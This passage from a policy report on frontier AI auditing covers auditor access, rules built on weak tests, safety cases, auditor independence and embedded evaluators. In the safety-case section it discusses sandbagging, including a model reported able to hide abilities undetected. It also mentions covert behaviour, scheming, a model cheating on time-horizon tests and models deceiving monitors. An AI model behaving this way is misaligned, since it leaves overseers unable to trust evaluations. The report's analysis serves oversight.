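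The main objection to deeper access is the security risk. Every additional person or computer with access to a model's parameters gives thieves another way in, and a stolen model can run without any safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a theft would also invalidate any safety argument that depends on testers having better access than attackers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

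Much of this conflict is avoidable, because an auditor can use a model's parameters without taking a copy. The developer can let auditors work on its premises, or run their experiments for them on its own computers and return the results. In the second arrangement, auditors have to place some trust in the developer to run the right experiment on the right model. Both arrangements also take time, which outside evaluators usually lack before a release.

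The access an auditor needs depends on what they want to establish. Queries are enough to prove that a model can hack into a network, but they are weak evidence that it can't, or that it isn't hiding something. A regulator who accepts either of those claims should want to know that somebody examined the model's internals. Company records may not be enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that even a million documents are useless to an auditor who can't talk to the staff.

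### Should the law wait for better science?

One could conclude from this that legislators should wait. There is no agreement on what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. If a statute requires a certain score on a poor measure, it gives that measure undue authority and gives developers a reason to improve the score rather than the product. The public may also take a passed test as proof of safety, which could be worse than having no test.

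Nguyen and colleagues accept most of the diagnosis but reject the conclusion. Two of them have held senior AI posts in the US government, Nguyen at the National Security Agency and Tabassi at NIST. They agree that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, but see this as a reason to design the institution differently. They think it should certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring, state openly that its early results are provisional, and be required to revise its methods. A related argument is that legal duties help the science mature, because they create a market for better tests and produce results that researchers can criticise.

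New York City's hiring law offers some evidence both for and against that argument. The law added to knowledge about the test, because without it Gerchick and colleagues would have had few published audits to criticise, if any. But demand alone didn't produce good audits or a better test, since employers had no reason to pay for anything better than the law required.

The disagreement therefore seems to be more about how laws should use test results than about when they should take effect. Laws can require testing, published methods and data retention while the science is poor, since researchers can at least learn from bad results what to fix, but rules that treat a pass as proof of safety should wait, possibly for a long time.

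### Rules for weak tests

A rule that responds to a positive finding is the least affected by these problems. If a model helps testers build a working attack, a law can require stronger safeguards without anyone knowing the exact failure rate. But the developer then has a reason not to look very hard, so the rule also needs to require a minimum testing effort, such as a set amount of computing per attempt, tests on a version of the model without safeguards, and a published account of what the testers tried.

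Rules that require a clean record can reward bad testing. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing 30 trials without a failure, but only about a 5% chance of passing 300, so a careless developer is more likely to meet the requirement than a careful one. The law could instead require developers to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a stated limit. A developer who ran 30 clean trials could then claim only that the rate was below about 10%, and would have to run more trials to claim a lower rate. This wouldn't solve the problem of unrealistic tests, but it would give developers a reason to test more.

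A single numerical threshold can work if models are far from it, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was from 40 hours. Near the threshold, a legislature has to decide who bears the risk when the result is uncertain. It could require safeguards whenever any reasonable scoring method puts a model above the threshold. Sol would then have needed safeguards, even though METR didn't think it was far more capable than existing models. That may be acceptable if the safeguard is closer monitoring, but much less so if it is a ban on release.

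Legal protection for passing a safety test is the hardest kind of rule to justify, because it relies most heavily on the weakest inference, that a system is safe because it passed. California's legislature was probably right to drop the presumption of reasonable care from SB 813, given what evaluators can currently measure.

Duties to keep records, report incidents and monitor models in use depend much less on whether a test predicts anything. An incident report describes something that has already happened while the model was in use. But by then somebody may have been harmed, so for the most serious risks a government can't rely on these duties alone. It can also make approval temporary, require a new test after any substantial change, and limit the first release to a few customers. If a model fails 1% of the time, a thousand uses produce about ten failures, few enough to investigate each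 one before the next million uses.

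## What would a safety case add to a set of test results?

A safety case adds the reasoning that connects test results to a decision. Developers often publish scores followed by a conclusion, and readers have to guess how one led to the other. In a safety case, the developer writes out each step so that a reviewer can challenge it. This is especially useful when the tests are weak. But nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents in the industries that use them, and few documents from AI companies come close to meeting the definition.

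### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of a safety case. The objective defines "safe enough". The scope specifies which system the case covers, who can use it and under what conditions. The evidence includes test results and expert opinions, and the argument explains why this evidence is enough. The objective has to be about an outcome rather than a process, because a developer can use the best available tests and still release something dangerous.

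In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, a developer has to show that a chatbot open to anyone with a free account has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The hypothetical safety case allows for a year of improvements in tools and prompting, after which the developer must write a new one. No practical test could confirm a probability that small, so the developer would have to rely mostly on argument.

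Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't give amateur criminals serious help in shutting down a hospital's computer network. "Serious help" means that a group that would otherwise fail could succeed. The claim covers public use through the developer's own servers for six months. A small safety case might rest on five premises:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Attackers need administrator access, which amateurs can't get on their own | Experts' review of past attacks |
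| 2. The test network resembles a real hospital's | Comparison by hospital security staff |
| 3. The model can't get administrator access on the test network | 60 attempts, no successes |
| 4. The testers drew out all the ability that amateurs could | Safeguards removed; more computing power than amateurs could afford |
| 5. New tools won't make the model much better at this within six months | Past gains from adding tools to similar models |

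The argument is that amateurs need administrator access, the model can't get it for them even in favourable conditions, and this won't change while the case is valid. A test report on its own would contain only the third row.

The developer should also record doubts, which safety engineers often call "defeaters", and answer them. A reviewer might point out that criminals can buy a stolen administrator password. The developer could rerun the test with the model already logged in as an administrator, or admit that the claim is too broad.

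*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says AI researchers often leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. It criticises a published template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. In the hospital example, this would mean going straight from 60 failures to the top claim.

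### A model that fails on purpose

The most serious doubt about the hospital case is that the model may have been able to do the task but deliberately failed, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did, premise 4 is false, and the 60 failures don't show that the model lacks the ability. The doubt is plausible because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected.

A rough calculation shows that even a small chance of a model hiding an ability makes failed attempts much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the ability and that it doesn't, and a capable model that was trying would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. After 60 failures, the chance that the model is capable falls to about 1%. But if there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hide its ability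 throughout the test, the chance that the model is capable after 60 failures is about 10%. Even after a million failures it would still be about 9%, because a model that was hiding its ability would keep failing.

The developer could answer by training a copy of the model on the task, which may bring out a hidden ability, or by looking for signs of deception in the model's internal computations. Each answer adds a claim that needs its own evidence. AISI made a similar point when it set out its plans for safety cases in 2024, saying that a failed attempt to break a safety measure is reassuring only if there is reason to think the people trying were skilled and had an incentive to succeed.

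If no answer is convincing, the developer can assume the model is capable and rely on safeguards instead, as OpenAI would have to with GPT-6.2 Astra. The safety case would then need tests of the filters, monitoring and customer checks, and the 60 attempts would hardly matter.

### Five premises at 95%

A reviewer should be less confident in the hospital case as a whole than in each of its five premises. If each premise is 95% likely to be true and the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With ten such premises, it would be about 0.60. To be 95% confident in all five together, the reviewer would need to be about 99% confident in each.

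Real premises are rarely independent, but assuming that they are gives a probability of about 0.77, which is close to the worst case. If no two of the five premises could fail together, their 5% chances of failure would add up to 25%, and the argument would hold with probability 0.75. If they always failed together, it would hold with probability 0.95.

The 0.77 is the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the hospital is safe. If the test network was easier to attack than a real hospital's, premise 2 is false and the developer loses its reason for believing the top claim, but the claim may well still be true.

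A developer can raise confidence by adding a second argument. If it also has a case based on safeguards that is 77% likely to hold, and the two cases are independent, the chance that both fail is only about 5%. But a model that deceives its testers may also deceive the monitors that are part of the safeguards, so the real chance is probably higher.

There is also no agreed way to arrive at the 95%. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an AISI post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists how to quantify confidence as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the numbers in a safety case for AI will mostly be expert guesses. Writing them down still helps, because a reviewer who would put premise 4 at 60% can see exactly where the disagreement is.

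### Who has to prove what

A reviewer of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so a missing measurement counts against the developer. This assumption matters most when the evidence is unclear. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was far below or far above 40 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours, OpenAI could have pointed to the standard scoring method and said that Sol was below it. In a safety case, OpenAI would have had to explain why the model was safe whichever score was right, or why the higher scores didn't matter.

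The reviewer of a safety case needs the power to reject it. In the process that Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe, a writer sends the case to a red team, which either rejects it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also reject it. All three could work for the same company, or the decision-maker could be a regulator. If the company can release the model whatever the red team concludes, the safety case hasn't really shifted the burden of proof.

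A regulator that uses safety cases can set an objective, for instance that a model must not help amateurs attack hospitals, and let developers decide how to meet it. One developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to help, while another relies on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues report that regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail already work this way and must approve a safety case before they grant a licence. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that AI regulators could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, even if the regulators have no power to block a release, so that the regulators can learn how to review them.

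This spares officials from writing rules about tests that soon go out of date, but it has considerable disadvantages. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has followed a public rule, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Two companies with equally good cases may get different answers because different officials read them. Officials who never have to write rules may also come to depend on the industry for their ideas of what is safe.

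A regulator also has to decide how much risk it will accept. British safety law often requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this principle could help with AI, where even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the expected harm infinite. But it isn't clear how, because if the harm really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and no one could ever release the model under this principle. The regulator would have to make a political choice, either to put a finite limit on the harm or to set a maximum probability.

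### Piper Alpha, Nimrod and the evidence that safety cases work

Britain introduced the first formal safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The best-known example came after an explosion and fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Workers had started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator of an offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations passed in 1992 made this compulsory.

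No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. This is weaker evidence that safety cases work than it looks, partly because Britain made other changes at about the same time. It required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines and moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the government department that also promoted oil production. Disasters this large are also rare. If one would have happened every 25 years on average without reforms, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of none in the 34 years since 1992.

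The Nimrod safety case is the standard example of a safety case going wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the fleet's safety case, the technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the accident, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

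Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. But the Nimrod case had an independent adviser and a customer with strong reason to care, and neither caught the problem. For AI, this suggests that an outside reviewer won't be enough if the reviewer shares the developer's assumption that the model is probably safe.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show how the system could cause harm. Civil aviation somewhat supports her doubts, because it is extremely safe and its regulators certify airliners mainly against detailed standards rather than safety cases.

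Supporters can answer that a good safety case already includes a search for harm, through recorded doubts and a red team whose job is to defeat the argument. This would help with confirmation bias if the red team gains something by succeeding, which may not be true of a consultant who hopes the same company will hire them again.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though they cite research showing that most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners can probably tell whether writing a safety case made them notice a hazard, but they are less able to judge whether it prevented an accident, or whether the same effort spent on ordinary hazard analysis would have done as well. No study appears to have separated the effect of the written argument from the effects of the engineering, regulation and inspections that usually come with it.

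A bad safety case may be worse than none. A manager who sees 60 failed attacks in a test report may wonder what the testers missed, but may stop wondering after reading a 200-page argument that the model is safe. Safety engineers call a case that merely confirms what everyone already believed "paper safety".

### What AI researchers have left out

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, accept the idea of safety cases for AI but think AI researchers use the name and leave out most of the method. Papers on safety cases for AI often cite aviation or nuclear power to justify them. If the AI versions leave out what engineers in those industries do, those industries' safety record is weak evidence of whether the AI versions will work.

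Their main criticism is that most proposed safety cases for AI start too late, once the model exists, and ask whether the developer may release it. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. They judge an aircraft safe based on both crash-free testing and a long series of design decisions, each meant to remove a hazard or make it less likely.

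For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would first ask whether it could remove the dangerous material from the training data. If it couldn't remove everything, it would train the model to refuse, then add further protections because such training is imperfect. The developer would record each step in a hazard log, and a named person would have to accept the remaining risk. In the hospital case above, nobody asked whether the developer could have made the model worse at hacking in the first place.

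Feakins and colleagues also give an example of risk reduction from OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose training cut models' covert behaviour from over 10% to under 1%. The developer could then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. But the method can't measure that risk, and the rate of covert behaviour in real use may be higher if the models recognised the tests.

Long (2026), a PhD student in the same York research community, doubts more generally in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that the established method transfers to advanced AI. Engineers normally start by defining the boundary between a system and its surroundings, then argue that the system is safe in the conditions it was designed for. They usually consider intended use rather than deliberate misuse. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended conditions, and misuse is one of the main worries about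 it. Long thinks applying the method to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work.

Both criticisms can be right. A developer can keep a hazard log and record its training decisions without any scientific breakthrough. That would make a safety case more complete, but it wouldn't show whether a model was hiding its abilities.

### Will companies produce convincing safety cases?

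AI safety researchers disagree about whether safety cases are worth much effort. Some think they mainly improve the developer's own thinking. Someone who has to argue that a model is safe soon notices, for example, that a problem too rare to show up in tests could still matter when millions of people use the model. Others agree with Leveson. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. That fairly describes good practice, but whoever writes the case still works for a company that wants to release the model.

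A more pessimistic group predicts that companies won't produce high-assurance safety cases for very powerful AI if it arrives within a few years. A high-assurance case would have to show that the chance of catastrophe was very low, perhaps well under 1%. The developer would need to protect the model from the best government hackers, which is extremely difficult, and show that the model wasn't secretly working against the developer. If good evidence had brought the estimated risk down to 3% and the limit was 0.25%, the developer would still need safeguards that reduced the risk twelvefold, and people would have to trust the estimate of how much those safeguards reduced it.

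The pessimists also expect a company that couldn't make such a case to carry on anyway, because stopping for years would mean losing to its competitors. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make its pledge to pause conditional on what rivals do supports this. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence against it, because OpenAI held back one model and continued to develop others, which set it back far less than stopping for years would.

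Westover (2026) makes the newest version of this objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 30 November. He considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, so that companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

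Westover also objects that blocking deployment doesn't address the danger that spies will steal a model or the methods used to build it. He would rather slow AI research directly, for example by banning companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

The objection about theft applies only to safety cases limited to deployment. The definition doesn't require that limit, so a regulator could require a case before training, with a premise about security. The objection about weak auditors is harder to answer. If nobody can yet write a good case for a dangerous model, a strict regulator would reject every case, which amounts to a ban, while a lenient one would approve cases that don't prove much. Westover thinks leniency is more likely, and the Nimrod case suggests that he could be right even when a company has hired an independent adviser.

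But the difficulty depends on the claim. The hospital case concerns one kind of attack by amateurs, and a developer could test most of its premises. Claims about a model that might be cleverer than its testers are much harder to support. A government could require safety cases for the first kind of claim now, while acknowledging that nobody can currently meet that requirement for the second.

### What companies have written so far

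In 2024, AISI noted that two developers had included safety cases in their plans for highly capable models. Anthropic promised "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind promised a safety case tested by a red team. Anthropic also published outlines of possible arguments that year, but it called them sketches and said a full safety case could easily be hundreds of pages long.

The documents closest to the definition of a safety case deal with one risk at a time. In 2025, Anthropic argued in a report that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of committing sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. Google DeepMind argued the same year that its models were almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Both companies supported a claim about an outcome with reasoning as well as test results. But their arguments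 relied partly on what the models couldn't do, so they weaken as models become more capable.

The Risk Reports that Anthropic's policy now requires aren't automatically safety cases, because the company may go ahead even if a report finds a significant risk. In an honest, well-argued report, the company could conclude that the risk is significant but that its rivals are just as dangerous, which would be the opposite of a safety case. Some people prefer risk reports because the author doesn't have to reach a reassuring conclusion. The disadvantage is that nobody has to show the model is safe enough.

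OpenAI went further in principle on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would address part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint about timing. OpenAI would ideally like the documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that a case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

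OpenAI's guidelines include some sensible, specific measures. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that block further progress. They should keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post, reports that OpenAI also wants written dissents and approval by its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist. Written dissents could reduce confirmation bias if those who approve the run have to answer them. The post describes the guidelines as a good list to aim for but expresses doubt that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

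OpenAI had earlier proposed safety cases, and by 18 November it said it was using them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as a new process and reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release to customers. OpenAI says this has slowed its releases. If the company keeps its safety cases private, outsiders can't tell whether they contain real arguments or are ordinary reviews with a new name.

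Judged against the four parts, the main documents compare as follows:

| Document | Does it claim that a particular model is safe enough? | Does it argue from evidence to that claim? | Is it a safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 sketches | Only for hypothetical models | In outline | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Nearly: it says one risk is very low | Yes | Close, for that risk |
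| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Only if the report finds the risk low enough | Usually | Depends on the conclusion |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card | Broadly, through OpenAI's decision to release | Partly; mostly results and safeguards | No, but useful evidence for one |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | No | No | No; they are advice on writing one |

Governments have mostly left safety cases to the companies. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring one, since developers who sign it must justify why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. Britain has used safety cases in other industries for 60 years but does not require them for frontier AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says the institute wants to help the industry develop standards and is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

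## Who should carry out the assessments, and who should pay?

A safety case needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it, but AI developers usually choose the reviewer, as they do most of their outside assessors. In the best experiment on this problem, which tested pollution audits in an Indian state, auditors reported much more honestly when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them. Some of the best-known AI assessors take no money from developers, but they still need access, which developers can refuse.

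Each kind of control a company has over its assessor adds to the conflict of interest. A company that picks its own assessor can avoid those known to be harsh. Because it also pays the fee, the assessor has a reason to please it in order to be rehired the next year. The company decides which systems, documents and staff the assessor sees, so an assessor who annoys it may get less access. If it also controls what the assessor publishes, outsiders can't tell strict assessors from lenient ones, so being strict doesn't improve an assessor's reputation.

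Being paid by the developer can distort an auditor's results even without a bribe. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the client for another five years, making the client worth $1 million. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%, at an average cost of $300,000. Overlooking the problem would carry a 5% chance of a scandal costing $2 million, or $100,000 on average. The auditor would therefore be $200,000 better off, on average, being lenient.

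Illinois's ban on making an auditor's payment depend on the result is sensible, but it doesn't change the numbers in this example, because the auditor is worried about losing future fees. Honesty would become the better choice if inspections raised the chance of discovery to 20%, or if somebody other than the developer chose the auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 473 factories to either the old rules or new ones for two years.

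In the second group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people.

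Pollution also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the factories that had polluted the most. More honest reports alone might not have reduced pollution, but the factories had a reason to respond because Gujarat's regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure, on the worst offenders.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. It also dealt with a quantity that a second engineer could remeasure. An inspector could rerun a hacking test on an AI model, but couldn't check in the same way whether an assessor was right to call the remaining risk acceptable. And assigning assessors at random wouldn't change much, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few organisations able to assess them.

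The design would suit audits of hiring tools better, because there are many employers and auditors, the impact ratio is a standard calculation, and a second auditor could recalculate it from the same data. New York City could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and check a sample of their work. This would give auditors less reason to please employers, though it wouldn't fix the metric or make employers admit that they use a tool.

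### What accountants changed after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen staff shredded documents about Enron as the scandal grew. A court convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but the firm had lost its clients by then.

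Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and discipline them. The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required independent board members, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a compulsory levy funds the PCAOB, so no auditor or client can punish it by taking business elsewhere.

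Some evidence suggests that inspections help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that blocked its inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls, though the countries may also have differed in other ways. Inspections haven't made audits reliably good. In 2023, inspectors concluded that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, though the inspectors had chosen those audits partly because they looked risky.

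The easiest lesson to apply to AI is to separate auditing from consulting. A firm that designs a developer's safeguards shouldn't then assess whether they work. A PCAOB for AI would be harder to create, because AI auditors have no rules for judging whether a model is safe that compare to accountants' detailed rules for recording a debt. Its inspectors could check whether an auditor did the work it described, but would often have no standard for judging whether the conclusion was right.

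### Platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act applied some of these ideas to technology companies. It requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It also can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. A company that rejects a recommendation has to explain why and say what it will do instead.

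These rules limit the worst conflicts, but an auditor can still depend on a client's fees for up to ten years. The audits also don't seem to have been the main source of enforcement. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation that the Commission opened two years earlier, before there were any audit reports.

These audits are a closer model for AI than audits of company accounts, because the auditor has to judge whether a platform has dealt with vague risks, such as harm to public debate. They also show how hard such judgments are without an agreed standard. The way the Act funds the regulator may be its most useful part for AI. The Commission pays for its supervision by charging these companies an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so it doesn't have to win them as clients.

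### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, a much wider range than the catastrophic risks in the American state laws. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a model can cause harm without reaching customers.

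Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an audit should make its readers. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | When it may be feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, company documents, some interviews | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
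| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, training logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, any decision, internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
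| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, an auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the tested model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor would track the company's computing power to make sure it hadn't trained a large model in secret. AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody trusts the company at all, such as an arms-control-style agreement between the United States and China.

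Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The 2027 dates assume that large investments begin soon. The names are useful even without the higher levels, because a reader who knows that an audit was at AAL-1 also knows that it offers almost no protection against a dishonest company. The reader couldn't learn this from the word "audit" alone.

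To keep auditors independent, the proposal would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. People who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on audits involving their former employer. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would have to count the refusal against it. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their income as a threat to their independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could meet that limit. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need ten clients paying equal amounts to get down to 10%, and there are barely ten such developers.

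Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They also know the work better than most people. Their interest doesn't make the levels any less useful, but it is a reason for someone else to check the recommendations on how much auditing to buy.

### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues want research on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, with progress by the end of 2026. They would require such an alternative at AAL-3 and above. They argue that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and that the arrangement would be easier to change before AI auditing grows.

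The most promising alternative is probably a pool like Gujarat's. Every large developer would pay a compulsory levy, and a public body would choose and pay the auditors. The developer could object to an auditor over a real conflict of interest, but it couldn't shop around for a friendlier one. The levy needn't be large. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. The weak point is that the public body might choose auditors badly or come under political pressure to choose lenient ones.

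Insurers could also pay. An insurer that would have to cover the damage from a cyberattack has a strong reason to want an honest report on the model before it sells a policy. But it has much less reason to care about losses above the policy's limit, and the worst AI risks could cause losses well beyond what any insurer would cover. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies altogether.

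Donors pay for much of the non-profit work. METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It does accept free access to models and computing from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is worth a lot. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that running a single AI agent through a hard benchmark such as ExploitBench can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Donations could perhaps cover that cost, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

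So ending the fee removes only part of the conflict of interest. Gujarat's factories had to let auditors in regardless of who paid for the audit. In most of the United States, no law yet gives AI assessors a similar right of access.

### Embedded assessors: what the companies promised

Anthropic announced its first embedded assessors on 15 October 2026. Their terms are fairly close to the employee-like access that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

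Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can remove details in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model designs are off limits. Anthropic apparently moved towards these terms during the negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

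The other assessors at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements a month later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a long commentary by the newsletter writer thezvi, includes much of OpenAI's and Apollo's wording. The table compares the published terms.

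| Assessor | Scope | Contact with staff | Internal messages | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Staff encouraged to share information | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | No Slack | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
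| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study still under discussion | No general right described | No Slack | After redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No Slack | No public results on models used only internally |
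| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing models' internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No Slack | Will publish what it learns as work progresses |

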